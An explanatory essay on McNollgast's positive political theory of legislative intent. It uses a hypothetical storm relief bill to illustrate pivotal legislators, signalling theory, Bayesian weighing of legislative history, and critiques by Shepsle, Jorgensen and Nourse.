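# Reading Statutes Through the Legislators Whose Votes Were Needed: McNollgast and the Positive Political Theory of Legislative Intent

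## What does it mean to read a law through the votes it needed?

Positive political theory uses formal models of people pursuing goals under rules to explain what officials do, without judging whether they do right. Scholars in the field have mostly studied how legislators with different aims strike lasting bargains, and how they delegate work without losing control of it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, three American scholars, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, applied this approach to law under the joint pen name McNollgast. In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast (1994) proposed that judges interpret an unclear statute by looking for the bargain among the people whose support turned the bill into law.

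Suppose the sponsors of a storm relief bill want to pay grants to "any farm" that a storm has damaged, but they are one vote short in the Senate. A senator who worries that the largest growers will take most of the money offers her vote if the sponsors change "any farm" to "any small farm". They agree, she votes yes, and the bill becomes law without a definition of "small". A year later, a farmer with 300 acres applies for a grant, the Department of Agriculture turns him down, and he sues.

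The chief sponsor told the Senate that "small" would exclude only the corporate giants. The senator who held out told her colleagues that she had in mind land one family can work by itself. Most of the others who voted yes probably never considered the word. The judge could side with the sponsor, who knew the bill best, or with an ordinary reader of English, who had no part in passing it. On the McNollgast view, the holdout's terms matter a great deal, because without her there would be no Act. The sponsor's speech matters less, because he gave up the broader law he wanted to get this one.

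The holdout was not the only person who could have killed the bill, though, and finding the others means following it through Congress.

### The path of a bill

Political scientists use the term "veto gate" for any point in the lawmaking process where a person or group can stop a bill. The table follows the usual textbook order. Both chambers have subcommittees, committees and party leaders, so a bill meets those gates twice.

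| Veto gate | Who can stop the bill there | How |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | Its chair, or a majority of its members | The chair never takes the bill up, or the members vote it down |
| Full committee | Its chair, or a majority of its members | The same |
| Floor schedule | The majority party's leaders | They give the bill no time |
| House Rules Committee | Its members, under the majority leaders' control | They withhold the special rule that sets the terms of debate and amendment |
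| House floor | A majority of the House | They reject the rule or the bill |
| Senate filibuster | 41 of the 100 senators | They deny the bill the 60 votes that end debate |
| Senate floor | A majority of the Senate | They vote no |
| Conference committee | Negotiators from either chamber | They fail to agree on a single text |
| President | The president | A veto, which only two-thirds of both chambers can override |

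The number of votes needed to end a filibuster has changed over time. Until 1975 it was 67, according to The Korea Times' *Bring back the full Senate filibuster to help America* (2026). Senate majorities abolished the later 60-vote requirement for nominations in 2013 and 2017 but have kept it for ordinary bills. Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* describes a Republican majority leader who kept the rule despite pressure from President Trump, and members of both parties who would still like to end it.

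Many bills do not go through the stages in the textbook order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). In the House, the most common way to pass a measure is "suspension of the rules", which the Congressional Research Service (2017) describes as a quick route for measures with widespread support. A reader who wants to know whose consent a law needed therefore has to find out which route its bill took.

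Some veto gates are also easier to get around than others. A subcommittee chair can refuse to consider the storm relief bill, and the rest of the chamber can overrule the chair, but doing so takes time and effort. The harder it is to overrule the chair, the more the chair can ask for in return for letting the bill through. A "pivotal" legislator is ordinarily the swing voter, like the holdout in the example, but because of this bargaining power McNollgast also apply the word to anyone who occupies a veto gate, including the subcommittee chair and the president. If the president had threatened a veto over the cost of the grants, and the sponsors had trimmed the bill in response, the trimming would be as much a part of the bargain as the word "small".

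### Intent, purpose and text

Legislative history is the record of a bill's drafts, amendments, committee reports, debates and votes. Legislative intent is what the people who passed the bill meant it to do. McNollgast use the phrase more narrowly, to mean the actual agreement about policy among those who enacted the statute. There is serious doubt about whether a body of 535 voting members can have an intention at all, and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle pressed that doubt in 1992.

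Judges and scholars disagree about what to do with this material. Intentionalists try to find out what the legislators meant. When the text is unclear, they turn to legislative history, especially committee reports, as *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) explains to law students.

Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve by passing the statute, and they read unclear words to serve that aim. Many use legislative history as evidence of the problem Congress wanted to solve.

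Textualists ask how a reasonable reader would understand the enacted words in their context. Most of them use legislative history, such as committee reports, sparingly because Congress never enacted it.

In the storm relief case, an intentionalist would search the committee papers for any discussion of farm size, a purposivist would ask which farms most needed help, and a textualist might look at how other farm statutes use "small".

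Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, treats purposivism and textualism as the two main theories today and older intentionalism as largely abandoned. She notes that scholars who separate the terms use "intent" for what legislators actually had in mind and "purpose" for the aim a reader attributes to them, though courts mix the two words freely. She attributes the shift away from intentionalism to the fact that legislators' real intent about the precise case in court is usually unknowable, so both modern camps construct an objective intent in its place. McNollgast, by contrast, looked for an agreement that actually took place.

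*Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, a 2006 Supreme Court case, shows how the choice of theory can affect a ruling. Parents had won a suit under the federal law on educating children with disabilities, which allowed a court to award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". They also asked for the fees of an education expert. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found the text clear and refused. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have awarded the fees, relying on the bill's legislative history and the law's aim of guaranteeing these children a good public education. According to the Congressional Research Service, Breyer conceded that his reading was less natural linguistically but thought it more likely legislatively.

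Textualists also make the practical complaint that Congress leaves behind so much paper that a judge can find support in it for almost anything. Judge Harold Leventhal once compared searching the record to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends". With the storm relief bill, a judge who sympathises with the farmer can quote the sponsor, and a judge who wants to protect the budget can quote the holdout. McNollgast grant that politicians misrepresent their views and that the record is full of contradictions. But unlike the textualists, they think a reader who knows how Congress makes decisions can tell which parts of the record to trust, and that this requires a model of voting.

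### Votes on a line

The simplest such model represents each policy as a point on a line. For the storm relief bill, the line measures the size of the largest farm that can claim a grant. Each legislator has an ideal point, the limit he or she likes best, and prefers limits closer to it. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if no bill passes. Here it is zero acres, because nobody gets a grant now.

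Suppose the five members of a chamber have ideal points of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 acres, and they vote on two proposals at a time. A proposal of 200 acres beats one of 400 by three votes to two, because the members at 50, 100 and 200 prefer it. It beats 100 by the same margin, with the votes of the members at 200, 400 and 800. The member at 200 and the two below her will vote for 200 over any larger number, and she and the two above her will vote for it over any smaller one. This is an example of the median voter theorem, which holds that when a policy varies along one line and members choose between two options at a time, the middle member's position beats every alternative. McNollgast observe that in this setting no coalition can win without her.

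If the sponsor prefers 800 acres, the chamber still settles on 200, even if he wrote the bill and made most of the speeches. A judge who reads "small" to mean 800 acres because the sponsor said so gives him a result he could not have won in a vote. McNollgast argue more generally that sponsors have to win over other members in floor votes, so the resulting compromises reflect the moderates' preferences more than those of the most ardent supporters.

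The rules of debate can shift the result, and so can the status quo. Suppose the sponsor also chairs the committee and brings his bill to the House floor under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. Members can then choose only between his figure and no grants. The member who prefers a limit of 200 acres is as far from zero as from 400, so she will accept any limit below 400. The chair proposes 390, which passes by three votes to two, and the farmer with 300 acres gets his grant.

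Suppose instead that an older law already pays grants to farms of up to 150 acres. If the bill fails, the member at 200 now keeps a limit only 50 acres from her ideal, so she will reject anything above 250. The chair proposes 240, which also passes, and the farmer gets nothing. The five members' preferences are the same as before, so the result differs only because of the existing law.

But McNollgast point out that members have to approve the closed rule before it binds them, and they are unlikely to do so unless they prefer the committee's bill to what they expect from a more open debate. The member at 200 has good reason to refuse, since open amendment would set the limit at exactly the figure she prefers. A chair who gets a closed rule anyway must be offering something else, such as expertise or a favour on another bill, and the one-line model leaves that out.

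The model leaves out how much each farm receives and who pays. Congress would have to settle those questions, and when a policy varies in several ways at once, there may be no position that beats all the others. It also omits the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto, and scholars disagree about which legislator is decisive once those are included.

### Principals and agents

An official at the Department of Agriculture will see the farmer's application, but none of the five members will. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), who may know more about it and may want something different. For example, a client who hires a lawyer to negotiate a contract cannot check every clause, so she relies on the lawyer's incentives to keep him honest.

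McNollgast find this relationship at two places in lawmaking. Each chamber delegates the drafting of bills to committees and their staff, and Congress as a whole delegates the job of carrying out laws to government agencies. In both places, those who delegate want expert help without giving up control of the result. A statute is therefore both a record of the bargain among legislators and a set of instructions to officials who took no part in it.

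Legislators can protect their bargain through the instructions they give an agency. They can fix what information it may use, how far in advance it must announce its plans, and who may appeal its decisions. The holdout in the storm relief case might have asked for a rule making the department publish a draft of its acreage limit before paying anyone, so that she and her allies had time to object. If she had won that rule, McNollgast would count it as part of the policy she agreed to, just like the word "small".

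The three authors began with this question of control over agencies. In 1994 McCubbins was a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Noll held a chair in public policy at Stanford, and Weingast was a professor of political science there and a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Their 1987 article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization* treated administrative procedures as instruments of political control. In a longer article in the *Virginia Law Review* in 1989, they began to examine how a court had read the Clean Air Act of 1970.

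Judges who read a statute, like agencies, are carrying out instructions that other people wrote, so McCubbins, Noll and Weingast could easily extend their work on agencies to judges. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner had complained in 1983 that methods of statutory interpretation lacked an overall theory of legislation, and the three set out to supply one. Their *Positive Canons* (1992), in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, dealt with how to identify the members of an enacting coalition and which of them were pivotal. Their 1994 article added the economics of information, to help readers judge which of those people's words and actions reveal what they really wanted.

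## Whose agreement is a statute, on the McNollgast account?

McNollgast begin by comparing statutes to contracts. In both, people with partly conflicting aims agree on terms that each prefers to no deal. They leave some questions open because settling every one in advance would take more time than it is worth.

Courts have long had to interpret incomplete contracts. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, whom McNollgast quote, describes contract law as filling the gaps with the terms the parties would have chosen if planning for the event had cost them nothing. Suppose a contract to ship furniture does not mention a dock strike, and the carrier could have insured against the delay for less than the customer could. Both would have been better off if the carrier had taken on the risk for a slightly higher price, so the judge makes the carrier pay for the delay.

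If the comparison holds, courts have the same job with statutes. If lightning starts a fire that destroys a farmer's crop, and the storm relief Act does not mention fire, the judge would ask whether the enacting coalition (the legislators, and usually the president, whose support turned the bill into law) would have wanted to cover the loss, and on what terms. The holdout gave her vote on condition that the money went to small farms, so she would probably not have objected to paying a small farmer whose field burned. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a judge can work out roughly which terms leave two businesses richer overall, whereas legislators trade in policies and votes, which are much harder to add up.

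### Why legislators would want courts to fill the gaps

The people who draft a bill divide their time between negotiating the policy, writing it down, and telling agencies and courts how to read it. McNollgast argue that drafters who trust judges to honour the compromise will spend less time on detail. They can also pass a loosely worded law before all the facts are known and leave officials to work out the rest. If they expect judges to ignore the compromise, they have to write longer statutes, and some bargains become too risky to make.

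Renegotiating is also harder for legislators than for two businesses. Hundreds of them would have to agree again, and the whole coalition behind a statute is unlikely to stay in office for more than a few months after it passes. McNollgast conclude that legislators have even more to gain from generous gap-filling than the parties to a contract do.

In *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform* (1994), the legal scholar Daniel Rodriguez develops this into an argument about incentives. He points out that members of Congress have plenty to do besides legislating, such as helping constituents deal with the bureaucracy or voting for doomed bills that please one group without much annoying another. If courts enforce the bargains legislators strike, members have more reason to make the effort to strike them.

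Some textualists would instead refuse to apply a statute whose words do not clearly cover the case, which leaves the farmer whose field burned where he was before the Act. McNollgast reply that this is the one result the coalition cannot have wanted, since nobody spends effort on a law to change nothing. That is a good answer to a judge who considers the word "small" too vague to apply at all, but a weaker one in the case of the fire, because members who wanted to change the law on storm damage may have been content to leave the law on fires alone.

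### One imaginary author

Several hundred people may vote for a statute, but the official who carries it out needs a single set of instructions. McNollgast therefore suggest reading its words as the preferences of a "fictitious decisionmaker" who embodies the compromises its supporters made.

McNollgast use the contract comparison again to answer Shepsle's doubt about whether Congress can have an intention. The parties to a contract always want different things, yet courts routinely ask what they intended. When one party is a corporation, a judge looks at what its chief negotiators said and ignores what a particular shareholder thought. A union's agreement with an employer also has a meaning, even if most members would have voted for some other offer had it been put to them.

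Shepsle was not persuaded. In *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* (1994), published in the same issue of the journal, he and Miriam Jorgensen argue that judges should discard the fictitious decisionmaker, mainly because a coalition may leave a conflict unresolved on purpose, which no single mind would do. They also warn that the rules of procedure may shape even a real compromise, so a judge should not treat it as the policy the coalition liked best.

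Under the closed rule, the five-member chamber passed a limit of 390 acres, although no member's ideal point was 390. Suppose a court later has to choose between a limit of 200 acres and one of 500 for something the Act left out, such as grants for drowned livestock. An imaginary legislator who liked 390 best would choose 500, because it is closer. But the members themselves, if they felt the same way about livestock as about crops, would choose 200 by three votes to two. McNollgast could answer that the chair's power to block amendments was part of the original deal, and that a judge should assume he would have had it again. The judge would then be reconstructing a negotiation, not one person's wishes, and would need to know who took part.

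### Finding the people who mattered

McNollgast describe the legislative process as a decision tree. At each node, the rules give someone a choice, and a pivotal member is anyone whose choice can determine which branch the bill follows. The subcommittee chair chooses at an early node, and the swing voter on the floor chooses at a later one.

To find the coalition, a reader traces the bill's route, identifies who controlled each decision along the way, and looks for what those people demanded in return for letting the bill through. McNollgast always count committee chairs as pivotal because they control their committees' agendas. Committee members who take responsibility for writing the bill are also pivotal, and majority party leaders often are. Members of the minority party can be pivotal if their votes supply the winning margin for an important amendment.

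How much influence each of these people had depends on three things:

- **Control of the agenda.** This is what gives a subcommittee chair bargaining power.
- **Information.** Party leaders usually know more than others about how members will vote. A leader who knows that the bill already has 60 votes in the Senate will not concede anything to a 61st.
- **Differences in policy goals.** The holdout could insist on "small" because the sponsors badly wanted a bill and she did not much mind going without one.

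McNollgast warn that two bills can take the same route with the same supporters and still reflect different people's wishes. For example, a senator who knows a lot about farming may force changes to a storm relief bill and then accept a banking bill as it stands.

Moderates have more say than enthusiasts because their votes are harder to win. Suppose 45 senators will vote for almost any storm relief bill, and another 12, from states with few farms, will go along with their colleagues. The sponsors need three more votes to end a filibuster. They have no reason to offer the first 57 anything, so the senators who supply the last three votes can set terms.

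The rules in *Positive Canons*, by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, depend on this distinction. A canon is a standard rule for reading statutes, and theirs are "positive" because they rest on a theory of how legislators behave. According to Rodriguez, the canons separate the legislators who shaped the final bargain from members whose support was easy to win, either because they would have backed the bill in any form or because they did not care about the subject. The reader then weighs the two groups' actions and statements differently. He adds that most of the canons are meant to reduce the influence of statements that had no consequences for the speaker. He also stresses that the pivotal members' words and actions matter as evidence of how the sponsors put a majority together, and that these members do not speak for the whole legislature.

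### When the president counts

McNollgast complain that courts looking for legislative intent cite congressional documents almost exclusively. Unless two-thirds of each chamber would override a veto, Congress must consider the president's views while writing the bill, so he belongs to most enacting coalitions.

If a president signs a bill that Congress could not have passed over his veto, a reader can infer that he preferred it to the policy that would have stayed in force without it, and that Congress dealt with his objections somehow. Congress may have compromised on the provision he disliked, or left it alone and given him something he wanted elsewhere in the bill. The difference matters when a court interprets that provision. His complaints about the cost of storm relief are a useful guide to how much a farmer should receive if Congress responded with smaller grants, but a poor one if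 it gave him a new weather laboratory instead.

The president's signature is weak evidence of what the bill means, because by then he can only accept or reject the whole bill. Any influence he had came earlier, while Congress was still adding and removing provisions. His veto threat also has to be believable. A president who wants cheaper grants can plausibly threaten to veto expensive ones, but a president who wants more generous grants would gain nothing by a veto that left farmers with none.

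A reader can ignore the president's preferences when Congress overrides his veto, or when the bill passes its key votes by such wide margins that an override looks likely. An override may bring new legislators into the coalition. If a bill first passed the Senate with 62 votes and all 100 senators vote on the override, its supporters need five more votes, possibly from senators who opposed it the first time.

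### Who is left out

Years later, it can be hard to tell how much weight each supporter's wishes carried in the bargain. McNollgast think it is usually easier to tell who had no part in it. They would give no weight to the preferences of the people listed in this table.

| Who | Why they are outside the bargain |
|---|---|
| Members who voted against the bill on key votes | They tried to stop it, even if they voted yes on final passage |
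| Members who filed a minority report against it in committee | The same |
| Members who offered amendments to kill or gut it, and lost | The same, though their defeat is evidence of what the coalition would not accept |
| Pivotal members whose wording others later changed | Their intent differed from that of the coalition that passed the final text |
| A president whose veto Congress overrode or could easily have overridden | Congress did not need his consent |

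Voting against a bill on final passage does not help a member who fought it earlier, because by then it will probably pass. A senator who tried to block storm relief may not want to explain a "no" vote to farmers with ruined crops.

Suppose one such senator moved to limit the grants to farms of 10 acres or less, and lost. His own idea of "small" counts for nothing, but the vote shows that a majority refused to write in 10 acres, and a farmer with 15 can use that in court. The vote does not show what limit the majority had in mind, because some members may have thought 10 acres too low while others wanted the Department of Agriculture to choose the figure.

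### Members who are hard to place

Jorgensen and Shepsle doubt that even identifying who was outside is this easy. One of their objections is that a bill changes as it moves through Congress, so it is not obvious which version a member must have supported. It could be the bill as introduced, the version that came out of subcommittee or committee, or the one the chamber finally passed.

A committee chair might oppose the word "small" on the floor, lose, and then vote for the amended storm relief bill. Under the rule about changed wording, a judge would disregard his preferences. If the rule applied to the whole Act, the judge would have to disregard them even on the parts that nobody amended. That seems wrong, because he may have written those parts and the chamber accepted them. The obvious fix is to apply the rule to each provision separately.

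Jorgensen and Shepsle agree that his views on the amended part should carry no weight, but they add that what he said about other provisions may reflect the version of the bill that lost. For example, he may have told the Senate that applicants would have to submit detailed accounts, thinking of large growers who employ accountants. A judge who relied on that remark after the amendment could require the same accounts from a family with 20 acres.

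During the Senate debate on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Senators Joseph Clark and Clifford Case wrote a long memorandum explaining the bill the House had passed. A rewritten version, the Mansfield-Dirksen substitute, then replaced that bill and became law, but courts went on citing the memorandum. Rodriguez is sceptical of it as evidence of what the coalition behind the substitute meant. How much the replacement matters in a given case seems to depend on whether it changed the words the two senators were explaining.

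The other objection concerns wrecking amendments, which members propose to make a bill so unattractive that its supporters abandon it. McNollgast know that legislators do this, but their rule about amendments that would kill or gut a bill covers only the ones that fail. Suppose an opponent of storm relief moves to extend the grants to golf courses, expecting the cost to frighten other senators away. If the amendment and the bill both pass, the rule does not cover the amendment.

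The opponent has now voted for words that are part of the law. If he votes against the bill at the end, he is plainly outside the coalition. If he votes for it because farmers at home expect him to, both votes look the same as those of a senator who sincerely wanted to help farmers and golf clubs. A judge who took the votes at face value might treat his speeches as a guide to how generous the golf course grants should be. Earlier votes in committee might reveal his opposition, and Jorgensen and Shepsle accept that careful work with the record can settle some cases of this kind, but they think the canons are still too crude to do so with much precision.

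## Which statements by lawmakers can a judge believe?

A judge who knows whose support the storm relief bill needed still has to work out what those people wanted, and they had many reasons to mislead. An opponent may exaggerate the cost of the grants to scare off supporters. A supporter may promise more than the bill delivers to please farmers at home. The sponsor who gave up "any farm" to win the holdout's vote can still tell the Senate that "small" hardly limits anything, hoping a judge will quote him.

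McNollgast call this probably the most persuasive argument against using legislative history. Their answer comes from the economics of signalling, which studies how an outsider can learn from an insider who may be lying.

### Costly actions and cheap talk

The outsider can learn in two situations. In the first, the insider has given up money, effort or other opportunities to do something. People rarely do this when they expect to end up worse off, so the outsider can rule out any version of the facts in which the insider would have done better to do nothing. Votes and negotiated amendments are actions of this kind, because members have many other demands on their time. If the holdout spent two weeks bargaining over the word "small", she cannot have thought it meaningless, whatever the sponsor says. Her effort is good evidence that the word mattered to her, but it doesn't show how many acres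 she had in mind.

In the second situation, someone can punish the insider for lying, so a lie is worth telling only if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. The outsider cannot be sure of hearing the truth, but can rule out lies whose expected penalty exceeds the expected gain.

A statement that meets neither condition is cheap talk. McNollgast borrow an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Representative Ken Hechler of West Virginia once used the House's permission to add remarks to the Congressional Record to announce, "I am not really speaking these words", because he was typing them in his office. He pointed out that he could just as easily have inserted a speech without comment, issued a press release, and let his constituents believe he had fought for them in the debate.

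McNollgast argue that Congress must punish some lies to function, because members specialise in a few subjects and rely on colleagues for the rest. A member who misleads the chamber while acting on its behalf can lose a committee chair or a leadership post. Even a member who keeps the post will need colleagues' trust on many later bills, so a reputation for honesty is worth having.

Members have no reason to demand the same honesty in ordinary speeches. Nobody can check whether a senator holds the views he professes, and most members want to be free to say what appeals to voters and donors. McNollgast therefore expect members to be truthful when they act for the majority but strategic when they speak for themselves.

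### How much weight each part of the record gets

The table lists the weights that follow from this argument. A floor manager is the member the majority appoints to steer a bill through debate and answer questions about it.

| Part of the record | Weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, including those rejecting amendments | The most | They are costly, and they override any statement that contradicts them |
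| Floor manager's answers | Heavy | The majority can punish a false answer, and members can vote no if they dislike a true one |
| Majority report of a committee | Heavy | Its writers act for the chamber and put their standing on later bills at risk |
| Explanations by conference negotiators | Heavy | The chambers appointed them, so the same penalties apply |
| President's explanation of wording he proposed | Some, if Congress enacted the wording | Congress could have changed the words or contradicted him |
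| Individual members' speeches | None | Nobody can hold the speaker to them |
| Minority views | None | Their writers do not speak for the coalition |
| Remarks added after the vote | None | They cannot have influenced anyone's vote |
| President's signing statement | None | Nobody in Congress negotiated it or can overturn it |

How much weight a statement deserves depends on the role in which the lawmaker makes it. Suppose the sponsor of the storm relief bill is also its floor manager. His opening speech in praise of the bill is cheap talk. If the holdout then asks him whether a farm of 300 acres counts as "small", his answer deserves more weight, because she can still withdraw her vote.

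A member's question during debate can also be useful to a judge. McNollgast ask why members bother to debate when the rules let them submit a few well-chosen words afterwards. One reason is that they have a particular worry and want the floor manager to address it. When someone who later votes yes asks such a question, the judge learns which issues the coalition cared about.

McNollgast argue that a defeated amendment rules out both its own words and any extension of the law that depends on them. If the Senate voted down an amendment to cover frost, the Department of Agriculture could not later pay for a frozen crop by calling the frost a storm. That seems right if the senators opposed paying for frost. It is wrong if they voted no because they thought the bill already covered it, and a judge cannot tell which from the vote alone.

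### What a floor manager's answer is worth

McNollgast use a numerical example to show how much a judge can gain from the record. A clause has four possible readings, and only one can be right. After studying the words and the purpose of the Act, the judge gives reading A a probability of 0.4 and readings B, C and D 0.2 each. In the storm relief case, A might define a "small" farm by its acreage, B by its income, C by its number of workers, and D by whether a single family owns it. A judge who stops there should choose A, and has a 60% chance of being wrong.

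The judge then opens the record and finds somebody in favour of each reading. If that were all, it would supply quotations for any ruling and no new information. But the four speakers are in different positions:

- A member added reading A to the record after the vote.
- An opponent gave B as his reason for voting no.
- Another member inserted C to explain why some of his constituents liked the bill.
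- The floor manager gave D, in answer to a question about the conference committee's report.

McNollgast treat the first three as equally uninformative cheap talk. They suppose the judge knows from experience that floor managers answer correctly 90% of the time.

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For each reading, the judge multiplies its original probability by the chance of hearing the manager say "D" if that reading is correct, then divides by the total for all four. If D is correct, the chance of hearing "D" is 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If one of the other three is correct, McNollgast put the chance at 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of D is now 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 0.69. The probability of A falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.15, so a judge who ignores the record and stays with A will be wrong 85% of the time.

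The figure for D is somewhat low because it assumes that the manager says "D" whenever he is wrong. That makes sense if he personally wanted D and would lie only to get it. If he is merely careless, his mistakes will be spread evenly over all the wrong answers. When A is correct, for example, he will say "D" only a third as often as McNollgast assume, because he will sometimes say "B" or "C" instead. D's probability then rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.207, or about 0.87, and A's drops to about 0.06. A judge who knows which reading the manager favoured can choose between the two calculations.

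### When two managers disagree

In a second example, the floor managers of the House and the Senate give different answers to the same question, one saying C and the other D. Each is still right 90% of the time. McNollgast list four possibilities: both managers are truthful (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), only the first is (0.09), only the second is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). They conclude that C and D each have a probability of 0.492 and that A has fallen to 0.011.

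Those results depend on counting the 0.81 in favour of both C and D. But the judge assumed that only one reading is correct, so two managers who contradict each other cannot both be right. If C is correct, one manager was right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, provided they answered independently. The same is true if D is correct. If A or B is correct, both managers were wrong, which has a probability of 0.01. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives the last column of the table.

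| Reading | Before the managers spoke | With "both truthful" counted for C and for D | With only one true reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.492 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.492 | 0.43 |

McNollgast describe the "both truthful" case as one in which the coalition disagreed and nobody noticed. That can happen, but it is a fifth possibility, and the judge has to give it its own prior probability. If the judge thought beforehand that there was one chance in 20 that the House had agreed to C and the Senate to D, hearing the two managers contradict each other would raise that to about one in two. The judge would then have to decide what to do if the two chambers had not agreed to the same thing.

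The correction does not change McNollgast's advice in their own example. A is still much less likely than C or D, and a judge who picks C or D is still more likely to be wrong than right. McNollgast suggest that the judge might then consider other things, such as which reading fits better with other laws or which one the agency has chosen, or might even strike the clause down as too vague.

The correction matters more when the words of the statute point strongly one way. Suppose the judge had started with a probability of 0.8 for A and divided the rest equally among the other three. With the double counting, the contradictory answers would push A down to 0.06, and the judge would abandon it. Without the double counting, A stays ahead at 0.39, against 0.29 each for C and D, because two officials who contradict each other are poor evidence against a clear text.

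### A manager with little to lose

All these calculations depend on how often floor managers tell the truth. McNollgast claim only that penalties deter some lies. Jorgensen and Shepsle add that a spokesman may value one large gain more than all his future dealings with colleagues, especially since they may not discover the lie for years, or may not punish him if they do. The temptation to lie is greatest for someone who is about to retire or move to higher office.

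Suppose a false answer about "small" would bring the sponsor something he values at 10, such as the gratitude of large growers in his state. He values his committee chair at 40, and there is an even chance that his colleagues will catch the lie and take the chair away. His expected loss is 20, so he tells the truth. If he plans to retire in a few months, the chair may be worth only 4 to him. His expected loss is then 2, so he gains more by lying.

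In the first Bayes example, if a manager's errors all favour D, he has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for D to be a better choice than A. If the judge thinks that a departing manager is right only 60% of the time, A remains the best choice, at 0.36 against 0.27 for D. McNollgast say that consulting the record never leads to a worse choice on average, but this assumes the judge knows roughly how reliable each speaker is. Jorgensen and Shepsle doubt that courts can reasonably weigh a politician's windfall against the value of his reputation.

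McNollgast have a partial reply, because one of their checks works before the vote. If members expect judges to follow the floor manager's answers, a majority that dislikes an answer can defeat the bill or make him correct himself, and his retirement plans make no difference to that. This protects the holdout if she asked the question and was listening for the reply. It offers less protection against a misleading sentence deep in a committee report that she never read. (Whether the committee wanted what the chamber wanted is a further question.)

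### Nourse's alternative: go by the rules of Congress

The law professor Victoria Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, thinks judges should worry less about who was speaking and more about the point in the process at which Congress settled the words. She complains that lawyers who would never mistake a dissenting opinion for the ruling of a court make the equivalent mistake with Congress all the time, because law schools do not teach its procedure. She offers five principles:

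1. Never read legislative history without knowing Congress's own rules.
2. Later decisions about the text outrank earlier ones, so read the record backwards.
3. Rank a document by how specifically it deals with the question in court, and how close it is to the decision on the words. The type of document does not settle its value.
4. Never cite the record without knowing who won and who lost the argument over the text.
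5. Expect courts and Congress to misunderstand each other. What looks ambiguous to a judge may be clear to a legislator who knows the rules, and what looks like an easy fix may conceal a serious conflict inside Congress.

Her example of the first principle is *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. A 1972 law requires certain committees "established or utilized" by the president to hold open meetings and publish their reports. The Court gave "utilized" an unusually narrow meaning and held that the law did not cover the American Bar Association's advice on possible judges. Textualists accused the Court of cutting the word out of the statute.

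Nourse, who had worked on cases under this law at the Justice Department, reaches the same result with a shorter argument. The House bill covered committees that the president "established", and the Senate's version said "established or organized". "Utilized" first appeared in the conference committee's report. Both chambers' rules forbid conference negotiators to add new matter, so a member reading the report was entitled to assume that the extra word changed nothing important. She argues that a judge should assume the same.

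The second principle can save a lot of reading. In *Green v. Bock Laundry*, also from 1989, the Court interpreted a rule about using a witness's criminal record against him. The majority reviewed treatises and model codes going back to 1942. Nourse thinks the relevant history was the bills the two chambers had passed and a page and a half of the conference committee's explanation.

### Where the two tests part company

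Nourse and McNollgast agree that the words of a bill's opponents are a bad guide to its meaning. Nourse gives the example of Abner Mikva, a congressman who later became a judge, who attacked a 1970 law on organised crime in what he called "hyperbolic terms". Mikva later complained that people kept using his remarks to prove how broad the law was. In 1981 the Supreme Court relied on those remarks while acknowledging that he had opposed the law.

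Nourse and McNollgast differ more over committee reports. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court relied on such a report when it held that a ban on importing workers under contract did not stop a New York church from hiring an English rector. Congress amended the bill after the report was written, so Nourse considers the report a poor source, however responsible the committee was. McNollgast would probably be wary of it too, because they disregard members whose wording others later changed. But they trust reports mainly because the writers had something to lose, which does not show whether a report was out of date.

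Nourse's test and the McNollgast view could lead to opposite rulings on the storm relief bill. Suppose both chambers voted to pay "small farms", and the conference committee changed this to "small farms or ranches". On Nourse's test, a member could assume that the new words made no real difference, perhaps because farms that keep cattle already counted. A judge would then turn down a rancher who grows nothing. On the McNollgast view, a late change is a good place to look for a concession. If the president had threatened a veto unless ranchers got money, adding "or ranches" would be the concession that won his signature, and the rancher should be paid.

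Nourse knows that Congress sometimes breaks its own rules, most often in spending bills. She argues that a judge should still assume that members followed them, just as judges already assume that members know the rest of the law. This assumption makes her test easier to apply, but the test would undo a new bargain that negotiators struck and both chambers accepted.

Nourse's main criticism of signalling theory is that judges cannot find the pivotal members after the fact. During the debate on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, President Johnson lent Alaska's senators an aircraft to go home after an earthquake, which helped secure their votes to end the filibuster. A call from the Archbishop of Dubuque won over a senator from Iowa. Neither fact helps a judge interpret the Act. Other bargains link one bill to another, and members strike them in private without keeping a record. Nourse also cites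 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who warned that McNollgast may have given judges "a tool that they cannot use".

McNollgast could answer that they are looking for people who demanded changes to the bill, not for a senator who wanted an aircraft. A judge would still have to tell the two kinds of senator apart, and the record may not help. Nourse avoids the problem by comparing successive versions of the text, which is usually possible even when nobody knows why a particular member voted yes.

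Nourse's method finds the right part of the record, but it does not settle whom to believe when several people spoke there. She accepts that a judge who has only raw debate should look for costly actions, as signalling theorists advise, and adds that statements against the speaker's own side are more reliable than statements for it. The sponsor of the storm relief bill, for example, wanted grants for every farm. If he had admitted to the Senate that the word "small" would shut out a grower with 300 acres, the judge would have good reason to believe him.

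## How does the method decide a real dispute?

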